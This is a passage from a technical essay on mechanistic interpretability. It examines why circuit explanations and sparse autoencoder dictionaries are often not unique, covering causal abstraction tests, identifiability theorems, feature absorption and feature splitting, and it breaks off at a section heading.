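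An intervention test compares predictions, so explanations that predict the same result for every intervention in the test pass or fail together, even if they disagree about the steps in between. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that if ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, this shows that the ablation has an effect, but not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. The effect also depends on how the rest of the system responds. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but permanently destroying the region impairs singing only for a while, so neither experiment alone would reveal what the region does.

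### How different are the explanations?

The very large counts overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and some of these barely differ. In several, two first-layer neurons are labeled NAND ("not both inputs are 1") and NOR ("neither input is 1"). A neuron in the next layer is then labeled "NAND or NOR" in one interpretation and a copy of NAND in another. These two labels would differ only if NOR were true and NAND were false, which no input can produce. Swapping activations could create that combination and might separate the two labels, but the circuit-first search used activations from ordinary data.

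The algorithm-first search did use interventions, and its results for the same network are more modest. Of 56 candidate formulas for XOR, four passed. They form two pairs, and the formulas within a pair differ only by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (X or Y)" into "not X and not Y". One pair is the not-both algorithm, and the other adds a redundant check that at least one input is 1. All four therefore express the same idea, but its location was still ambiguous because either of two neurons could represent "at least one".

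Even with this discount, fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions. Training to a much lower loss only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

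### Evidence from language models

Two different circuits for the same behaviour are enough to show that a circuit explanation is not unique, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair for indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. Both circuits had perfect accuracy but shared only 4.1 percent of their combined parts.

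Different circuits may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a word fragment from earlier in the text. The circuits came from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and from inputs with either rare or common fragments. Although the circuits differed with the kind of input, connections found with only one kind also helped on the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of input also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues suggest that the search algorithm draws from an equivalence class of circuits that work equally well. If so, a circuit's list of connections isn't canonical, though the computation it carries out might be.

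Their results also show that a circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how strict the test is. One common test keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including those the search discarded. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The result of a causal test also depends on the type of intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The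 model relied on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This happened mostly when the model had been less sure of its original answer. The pilot study used at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

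### When the alignment does the work

In the Boolean experiments, each variable had to correspond to whole neurons. Under superposition, features don't line up with neurons, so researchers often change coordinates by applying an invertible map $\phi$ to a layer's activations. They swap some of the new coordinates between inputs, then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to maximize the IIA. In practice $\phi$ is usually a rotation, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, also allows nonlinear maps.

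Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, as long as the swapped values are ones that inputs can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
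- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron and still leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on $\phi$ being able to compute the algorithm itself. Because each input produces distinct activations, $\phi$ can in effect look up the input and write the algorithm's variables into separate coordinates, while the spare coordinates hold the remaining information. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the new combination to activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm requires. A perfect IIA is then due to what $\phi$ contains and is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

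Real transformers meet some of these assumptions only approximately, but experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for indirect object identification whose only intermediate variable is the order of the two names. With non-linear maps, they reached near-perfect IIA on language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. With rotations, IIA was near perfect only on a fully trained model.

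The learned map failed, however, when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. On a different task, one algorithm stayed near 50 percent even with non-linear maps, apparently because the maps weren't powerful enough. A perfect map can exist but be hard to learn, and researchers can detect a map that has only memorised its training examples.

### Stricter tests

Allowing only simple maps blocks the theorem but doesn't guarantee a unique alignment. There were 159 XOR alignments even with no change of coordinates. The restriction also makes the result depend on an assumption about how networks represent information. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, but they admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of such maps. Testing the map on new kinds of input,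 such as unseen names, removes overfitted alignments but can still leave several good ones.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring that an explanation account for all the network's internal states, and that anything it leaves out be shown to have no effect. In the hand-built network, this would rule out both short algorithms in favour of a longer account that covers both layers. Parameter decomposition applies a stricter ablation condition of this kind to weights. Méloux and colleagues are less hopeful about choosing the simplest explanation. Neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation. Description length is a more precise way to break ties.

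*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects instead that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it hard to compare explanations that are partly right. The paper treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, but one that needs other theory alongside it.

Researchers could keep the same test and look for networks in which it leaves fewer explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, trained small networks on Boolean tasks under varying conditions. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit, and wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but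 had increasingly redundant circuits. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on several functions had fewer explanations. It also suggests that counting circuits can be misleading, since many may be variants of one pathway.

### Living with several explanations

Perhaps we don't need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but give identical predictions. The hand-built network supports this view, because two engineers with different explanations could both edit it successfully. Setting $q$ to 0 turns it into a network for OR, as expected from the not-both algorithm. Setting $r$ to 0 makes it output 1 only for $(0,1)$, as expected from the two-cases algorithm.

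This defence covers only the interventions and inputs for which each explanation has been reliable. It doesn't support the claim that the network computes XOR in one of these ways and not the other, or that an inventory of its parts is complete.

### Assumptions that go unstated

A causal test can support a stronger conclusion if it comes with assumptions that rule out the alternatives. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether researchers state these assumptions. None of the 30 papers in their largest audit had a section on identification assumptions. Depending on the coding rule, between 19 and 26 of them used a measure of success, such as faithfulness to the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify the claim.

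These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found a dedicated section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu's main audit searched the main texts, but of only ten papers. It found no dedicated section either, though six papers discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the audit can't establish how common the omission is.

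For work that attributes behaviour to individual SAE features, Lin and Liu list four assumptions:

- The dictionary recovers the model's true feature directions and not an arbitrary rotation of them.
- The features do not divide into simpler ones.
- Each feature corresponds to a single concept.
- The dictionary includes every feature that matters causally.

Apart from the demand for a single concept, these closely match the requirements that canonical units be unique, atomic and complete. The usual causal evidence doesn't test them. If strengthening a latent makes a model talk about Paris, the latent's direction affects what the model writes, but a direction from a different dictionary might do the same. Lin and Liu propose that authors list their assumptions and either test each one or state what finding would count against it. Testing the assumption about true directions is partly a mathematical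 problem, because it depends on whether sparsity leaves only one dictionary that fits the activations.

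## When does sparsity guarantee a unique dictionary?

An SAE represents each token, which is a word or a piece of one, as a combination of dictionary directions. If the activations for many tokens are the columns of a matrix $X$, a perfect reconstruction (ignoring the constant offset) has the form

$$X=DA.$$

The columns of $D$ are the $m$ directions, and each column of $A$ is a *code*, the list of strengths for one token. This equation alone can't determine $D$, because for any invertible matrix $Q$,

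$$DA=(DQ)(Q^{-1}A),$$

so the dictionary $DQ$ fits just as well. Removing this ambiguity requires an extra assumption, and sparsity is only one of the candidates.

### Independence and repeated measurements

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the entries of a code are statistically independent. Suppose two independent sources are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their joint values fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where a large value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, so they cannot be the sources. Independent Gaussian sources of equal spread form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Comon's 1994 theorem shows that if the columns of $D$ are linearly independent and at most one source is Gaussian, independence determines $D$ up to the order, sign and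 scale of its columns.

ICA relies on the sources combining linearly. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that independence is not enough to identify the sources when the map from sources to data can be any nonlinear function. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of factors have the same distribution and explain the same data, but mix all the original factors together. This set back research on "disentanglement", which aimed to recover separate factors, such as an object's colour and position, from unlabelled images. SAEs avoid this problem by assuming that activations are linear in the codes and that the codes are sparse.

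Another way to remove the ambiguity is to observe the same parts in several combinations. Suppose each of several matrices is a weighted sum of the same $R$ rank-one parts, with different weights in each:

$$T_k=\sum_{r=1}^{R}c_{kr}\,a_rb_r^{\top}.$$

The matrices can be stacked to form a three-way tensor. The 2-by-2 identity matrix has infinitely many decompositions into two rank-one parts. But if the same two parts, with different weights, must also add up to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, their output directions have to be eigenvectors of that matrix, so only the decomposition along the coordinate axes works.

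Kruskal gave a general condition in 1977. Let $\kappa_A$ be the largest number such that every set of $\kappa_A$ of the vectors $a_r$ is linearly independent, and define $\kappa_B$ and $\kappa_C$ in the same way for the other two sets of vectors. The decomposition is unique, up to order and to rescalings that cancel within each part, if

$$\kappa_A+\kappa_B+\kappa_C\ge 2R+2.$$

In the example, both sides equal 6. With only one matrix, each part has a single weight, so $\kappa_C$ is at most 1. Since $\kappa_A$ and $\kappa_B$ are at most $R$, the left side is at most $2R+1$, so the condition fails. The activations of one layer form a single matrix, so Kruskal's theorem doesn't help unless an analyst can add a third index, such as which model the activations came from, and has reason to think the same directions recur at every value of that index.

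### What sparsity requires

Sparsity can guarantee a unique dictionary from a single matrix of activations, even when the codes aren't independent. Suppose a dictionary has three linearly independent directions in three dimensions, and each token's activation combines exactly two of them. The activations then lie on three planes, one for each pair of directions. With enough tokens on each plane, any other dictionary that has three directions and uses two per token must produce the same three planes. Each of its directions must therefore lie on a line where two of the planes cross, and these lines are the original directions.

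A code is *$k$-sparse* if it has at most $k$ nonzero entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that when $k$ is smaller than $m$, an invertible matrix that keeps every $k$-sparse code $k$-sparse can only reorder and rescale the code's entries. This removes the ambiguity due to $Q$, except for order, sign and scale.

Under superposition there are more directions than dimensions, so two different codes can give the same activations even when the dictionary $D$ is fixed. If two such codes $a$ and $a'$ are $k$-sparse, meaning each has at most $k$ nonzero entries, then $D(a-a')=0$ and $a-a'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some set of at most $2k$ directions is linearly dependent. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. If the spark is greater than $2k$, each list of activations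 has at most one $k$-sparse code. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to SAEs, along with the requirement that the codes be diverse enough.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that a dictionary with this property can be unique even when nobody knows it in advance. As Hillar and Sommer summarise the result, the rival dictionary must satisfy the spark condition as well, and both sets of codes must meet four conditions:

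- Every code has exactly $k$ nonzero entries.
- Every possible choice of $k$ directions occurs in at least $k+1$ codes.
- Any $k+1$ codes that use the same directions span a $k$-dimensional space.
- Any $k+1$ codes that use different sets of directions span a $(k+1)$-dimensional space.

Hillar and Sommer require only that the alternative dictionary have $m$ directions and $k$-sparse codes. Suppose the original dictionary satisfies the spark condition and each choice of $k$ directions occurs with $k+1$ random codes. Then, with probability one, any method that reconstructs the data exactly using $m$ directions and $k$-sparse codes has found the original dictionary and codes, up to order, sign and scale.

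The amount of data this takes is

$$N=(k+1)\binom{m}{k}.$$

For an SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token, the sample size is about $10^{98}$ tokens. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained SAEs of this size on 512 million tokens, so Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't guarantee that a real SAE's dictionary is unique. It doesn't show that the dictionary isn't unique either, because a sample that large is sufficient but perhaps far from necessary. Hillar and Sommer say that their sample sizes leave room for improvement.

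### Do language models meet the conditions?

Features of text are not independent. For example, features for city names and country names tend to occur in the same passages. ICA's independence assumption therefore fails, and its standard theorem also doesn't allow more sources than dimensions.

Random directions easily satisfy the spark condition if $2k$ is at most the number of dimensions, but a learned dictionary isn't random. If it contains latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the third direction is the sum of the first two, then its spark is at most 3, so the condition fails for every $k$ of 2 or more.

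Real activations also don't fit a sparse model exactly, so directions that are almost dependent cause trouble too. Nelson and colleagues use a condition that allows for this. They take any two tokens and the latents that are active on either, and require every combination $z$ of those latents to keep nearly its original length:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

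The smaller $\delta$ is, the closer these latents are to being at right angles. The condition used here covers only the combinations of latents that occur in the data, whereas the classical version covers every possible set of a given size, which is far too many to check.

They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both have low reconstruction error on almost every input and their codes are rich and diverse. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. On the small language model Pythia-160M, their SAEs had mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179 on activations scaled to length one, which is still some way from the theorem's ideal case of zero error.

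The assumptions about codes are *richness* and *diversity*. Richness requires that each latent is sometimes the only one that two tokens share. It also requires that any two latents are sometimes active on separate tokens that have no latents in common. Diversity requires the strengths of each set of active latents to vary enough. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues tried to state the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original diversity assumption was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one, which they argue fails only in pathological cases.

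Richness is more doubtful, because it excludes two kinds of feature that language models plausibly have. If one feature means "is the word *short*" and another means "starts with S", two tokens that share the first also share the second, so no two tokens share only the first. Similarly, if some feature is active on every token, every pair of tokens shares at least one feature. An SAE's constant offset can account for such a dense feature only if the feature's strength never varies. A dictionary with one latent for each of these features would violate the theorem's assumptions, but an SAE that represents the same information in another way might satisfy them.

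Other theorems relax different conditions. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but the identifiability result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) doesn't require that number in advance. The result covers superposition and identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, provided that each data point contains only a limited number of them and further conditions hold. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that, as features become extremely rare, the true features are the unique minimum of the SAE's loss if no two feature directions have a positive overlap and the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are features. In that limit, almost every active input has only one feature, which is very different from the assumption behind an SAE with 40 active latents per token.

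### When the encoder misses the best code

Uniqueness theorems describe the best solution, which an SAE may not find. Even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has four directions in one plane. Either of two pairs of these directions can produce any point in the plane, so two encoders can use different latents and reconstruct the activations equally well.

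They also tested encoders on artificial data that they knew had a sparse solution. The data had 768 dimensions and came from 4,096 random directions. When SAEs could use negative as well as positive strengths, separate runs found very similar dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935. But the sets of latents that two runs used for the same input overlapped by only 49 percent. A slower search algorithm applied to the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 91 percent, which suggests that the SAE's nearly linear encoder was limiting the overlap. An encoder that refined its output in five steps reached 99.7 percent.

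The remedy did not work on Pythia-160M, where the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error but lowered the overlap between runs from 53 to 38 percent. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is mostly optimisation, but note that their SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations adequately.

### Does SAE training leave out a necessary property?

Dhor and Chen attribute disagreement between SAEs to the training objective. They argue that a dictionary is identifiable only if it is invariant from layer to layer, meaning that the strengths after the next layer are linear combinations of the current ones, apart from a contribution from attention. SAE training doesn't require this, so they conclude that the disagreement is structural and that tuning can't remove it.

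Dhor and Chen's proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It shows that their theorem doesn't apply to SAEs, because one of its assumptions generally fails. That assumption is sufficient for identifiability, but they don't show that it is necessary. The sparse coding theorems guarantee a unique dictionary without referring to later layers. Moreover, Dhor and Chen prove only that a set of eigenvalues is identifiable, so even an invariant dictionary could have directions that vary between runs.

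They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an added penalty that encourages invariance. With this penalty, the eigenvalues estimated from separate halves of the data moved 41 percent closer together, but the average similarity between dictionaries from different seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.43.

The evidence that SAEs are especially far from invariance is also mixed. Dhor and Chen compared small groups of SAE latents with two other kinds of dictionary. They had set a target beforehand of finding the predicted order in at least 80 percent of cases, but they found it in 49 percent of the 75 cases. The SAE was about twice as far from invariance as their own dictionary when they chose the latents that were active most often, but it was closer to invariance when they chose those whose activations varied most.

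### The sparsest dictionary can differ from the true features

Suppose a general feature with direction $p$ is active on 10 percent of tokens. A specific feature with direction $s$ is active on 1 percent, and only when the general one is. "Starts with S" and "is the word *short*" could be such a pair. If both features have strength 1 whenever they are active, the activations are $p$ on 9 percent of tokens, $p+s$ on 1 percent, and zero on the rest. Two dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly:

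| Dictionary | Latents used for $p$ | Latents used for $p+s$ | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $s$ | 1 | 2 | $0.09+0.02=0.11$ |
| $p$ and $p+s$ | 1 | 1 | $0.09+0.01=0.10$ |

The second dictionary is sparser because its general latent stays off on the word *short*, even though the word starts with S. The specific latent represents the starting S instead, an effect called feature absorption.

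No dictionary can average fewer than 0.10 active latents, because every nonzero activation needs at least one. A dictionary of two latents reaches 0.10 only if one points along $p$ and the other along $p+s$. The sparsest two-latent dictionary is therefore unique up to order and scale, but it isn't the pair of features that generated the data. Looking for the smallest dictionary wouldn't recover that pair either, since both dictionaries have two entries.

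Many SAEs penalise the total strength of their latents instead of the number that are active. If $p$ and $s$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for the separate latents is 0.11. The direction $p+s$ has length $\sqrt2$, so the penalty for the absorbing pair is $0.09+0.01\sqrt2\approx0.104$. The absorbing pair also has the lower penalty at other angles, because $\lVert p+s\rVert\le\lVert p\rVert+\lVert s\rVert$.

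Fixed strengths are a simplification. If the strengths $a$ and $b$ vary independently, the activations on the rarer tokens are $ap+bs$. They spread over part of a plane, and exact reconstruction needs two latents there. But the specific latent doesn't have to point along $s$, because

$$ap+bs=(a-tb)\,p+b\,(s+tp).$$

For almost any $t$, the dictionary with directions $p$ and $s+tp$ uses the same number of latents, 0.11 per token. Counting active latents therefore fails to determine the specific direction. A penalty on strength does distinguish between the options, but it favours absorption. With $p$ and $s$ at right angles, the cost on these tokens is

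$$a+b\left(\sqrt{1+t^2}-t\right),$$

which decreases as $t$ grows. The specific latent takes on more of the general direction until the general latent's strength, $a-tb$, would become negative on some tokens.

Checking whether training runs agree would not reveal the problem, because every run could find the absorbing pair. The result would then be statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable.

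If the aim is the sparsest description of the activations, the absorbing pair is canonical by the standard the analyst chose, though inconvenient to read. It is a poor basis for editing, however, because an engineer who deletes the "starts with S" latent would leave the same information in the latent for *short*.

### Absorption in language models

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the concept of absorption and showed that it occurs in practice. They first trained an SAE with four latents on data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned an absorbing pair for those two and still recovered the other two.

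They then looked for latents that track the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", but on the token for *short* it did not activate and latent 1085 did. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was, but it was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's tendency to give the correct letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, so the model was relying on that absorbed component.

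To measure absorption more widely, they trained a linear classifier to recognise each first letter and looked for tokens that it classified correctly but the SAE's letter latents missed. They counted absorption when one other latent, pointing partly along the classifier's direction, had a much larger causal effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in sparser SAEs and in larger dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent is only weakly active. It also covers only one task, spelling, where each word has an obvious right answer.

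More recent theory concerns a related but different case. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a general concept such as fruit, with direction $v$, and several specific ones such as apple and banana. Each specific direction is $v+\alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. Suppose $k$ of the specific concepts are present together and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent for each concept costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the general direction costs $\lambda$ but loses the specific parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2k$. The general direction alone is therefore cheaper when

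$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With two concepts present, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and it falls towards $\alpha^2$ as more are added. With one, there is no threshold, because a specific latent has the same sparsity penalty as the general one and no error. Zhang and colleagues also use the word absorption when a general latent replaces specific ones, which loses information. They acknowledge that this differs from the case of *short*, where a specific latent replaces the general one without reducing accuracy, for any positive $\lambda$.

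In 12 of 16 settings, SAEs trained on artificial data switched from specific latents to the general one close to the predicted point. Zhang and colleagues also compared general and specific directions in Pythia-160M across held-out groups of related nouns. The results matched the predicted ordering, with correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 in two layers. They had developed this measure after finding that group size dominated their preregistered one. Adding the general direction to the model's activations raised the model's preference for the general category, but adding a specific direction had the same median effect. They therefore attribute the effect to the space that the related directions span together.

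An analyst could use a looser equivalence relation and compare planes instead of individual directions. The pairs $\{p,s\}$ and $\{p,p+s\}$ would then count as the same answer because they span the same plane. The plane is easier to determine, but it doesn't show which direction means "starts with S".

Another option is to change the training objective. Chanin and colleagues suggest sparse coding that accounts for hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries, favour general directions in the smallest one. Zhang and colleagues argue heuristically that if the smallest dictionary fixes the general direction, the only remaining choice is whether to add a latent for each specific part, which is worthwhile when $\lambda<\alpha^2$. Such methods can keep the general latent active where plain sparsity would turn it off, but they do this by adding a preference for general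 directions, so the dictionary they select is canonical only relative to that preference.

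## Do the units stay the same when the dictionary grows?

Most theorems about sparse dictionaries take the number of latents as given, but on a real model the analyst chooses it. As Leask and colleagues recount, early SAE researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's true features. If they were right, the list of latents should stop changing once the dictionary is big enough.

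### What a larger dictionary should preserve

Let $D_m$ be the dictionary that a method selects when it may use $m$ latents. Two conditions would together make the choice of size harmless:

- *Persistence*: if $m<m'$, every latent in $D_m$ has a counterpart in $D_{m'}$.
- *Saturation*: there is a size $m^*$ beyond which additional latents stay unused.

A counterpart must have nearly the same direction and activate on nearly the same inputs. A matching direction isn't enough, because absorption can stop a general latent from activating on some of its inputs without changing its direction.

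If both conditions hold, the network determines $m^*$, and any dictionary size at least that large gives the same list. Persistence without saturation would still be useful, because every dictionary would be part of one longer list and its size would only affect how much of that list the analyst sees. If persistence fails, different sizes give conflicting lists.

A dictionary can grow by adding a unit that was missing or by replacing an old unit with several narrower ones. Only the first is compatible with the old units persisting. Researchers call the second *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite an early case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as plain characters, split into three in a larger SAE, with one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text. They also cite a large SAE that gained latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller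 one hadn't represented, which looks like an addition.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed *SAE stitching* to distinguish latents that add new information from latents that replace existing ones. The method moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If a latent lowers the error, it probably carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, it probably duplicates information that the smaller SAE already represents, and should replace the related latents there.

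Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by direction. A latent with direction $d'_i$ in the larger SAE is *novel* if

$$\max_j\ \frac{d_i'\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i'\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}<\theta,$$

where the $d_j$ are the smaller SAE's directions. Otherwise it is a *reconstruction latent*. The cutoff $\theta$ was 0.7 for GPT-2. They linked each reconstruction latent to every old latent above the cutoff, and swapped linked groups as a whole.

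Their eight GPT-2 SAEs came from the residual stream at layer 8. Each trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty:

| Latents | Active per token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 6,144 latents upward, the number active per token hardly changes, but the error falls by another 30 percent. The reduction shrinks with each doubling, from 18 percent to 6 percent, but the error hasn't levelled off by the largest size.

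In the larger of the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43 percent) were novel. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent, which closed roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs' errors.

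Changing only the seed had a much smaller effect. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 3,072 latents that differed only in their seeds, and found that 94 percent of latents had a match above the same cutoff.

The remaining 879 latents in the 1,536-latent SAE resembled old ones. Since there were only 768 old latents, at least 111 of the 879 must have the same closest match as another. At this small size, most of the net growth of 768 latents therefore seems to come from additions, with 657 latents that look new and 111 that look like extra versions of old ones.

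This count depends heavily on the cutoff, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data. Suppose a latent for commas combines a general punctuation direction with a specific component at right angles to it. If the specific component is only 3 percent longer than the general one, the cosine between the latent and the punctuation direction falls below the cutoff of 0.7. The latent then counts as novel, although it could equally well be a refinement. For two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the cutoff that best separated helpful from redundant additions was 0.4. Both kinds of latent appeared in that comparison too, and *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop paper, also found both in Pythia-410M.

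The effect of swapping on reconstruction is less clear. Leask and colleagues report in one place that swaps improve it on average, and in another that they generally make it worse, but they consistently find that swaps reduce the number of active latents. Some reconstruction latents also resemble several old latents at once, so they look like combinations, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can therefore merge old units as well as divide them.

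### Decomposing the latents themselves

If latents in a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction.

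The Einstein latent contained astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, as well as science, fame and Germany. A latent for rugby broke up into sports, leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The one for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To check that such labels are informative, they showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, which would rarely be on the same subject as the right one.

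The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from the small SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. So the parts of the large dictionary's latents are approximately the units of a smaller dictionary.

This is good evidence that many latents share structure, but weaker evidence that they aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the other 45 percent could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even a perfect decomposition of a direction wouldn't show that the network computes with the parts separately. The meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size, and a larger dictionary might split "scientist" into finer parts.

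### Why splitting lowers the loss

Suppose three punctuation marks are equally common and never occur together. Their activations are $p+s_1$, $p+s_2$ and $p+s_3$, where $p$ is a shared direction of length 1 and each specific part $s_i$ has length $r$. All four vectors are at right angles to one another. Three dictionaries could represent these tokens:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per token | Squared error |
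|---|---|---|---|
| One general latent | 1 | 1 | $\tfrac23r^2$ |
| Three specific latents, $p+s_i$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| General latent $p$ and three parts, $s_i$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Moving from one latent to three removes the error without activating more latents. Adding $p$ as a separate latent uses another dictionary entry and makes the code less sparse, so training for sparsity favours leaving it out. No latent then represents punctuation in general, although every specific direction still contains $p$.

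The training loss penalizes errors and active latents, but not the number of dictionary entries. When $m$ is fixed, however, splitting a feature uses latents that could represent missing features instead. If punctuation occurs on 10 percent of tokens and $r^2=0.1$, splitting it reduces average squared error by about 0.0067 with two extra latents, or 0.0033 per latent. Adding a missing feature of length 1 that occurs on one token in a thousand would reduce the error by at most 0.001. The dictionary therefore splits punctuation first and includes the rare feature only when $m$ is larger.

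In this example the splitting would end at three latents. Some features may offer no such endpoint.

### A circle has no natural number of parts

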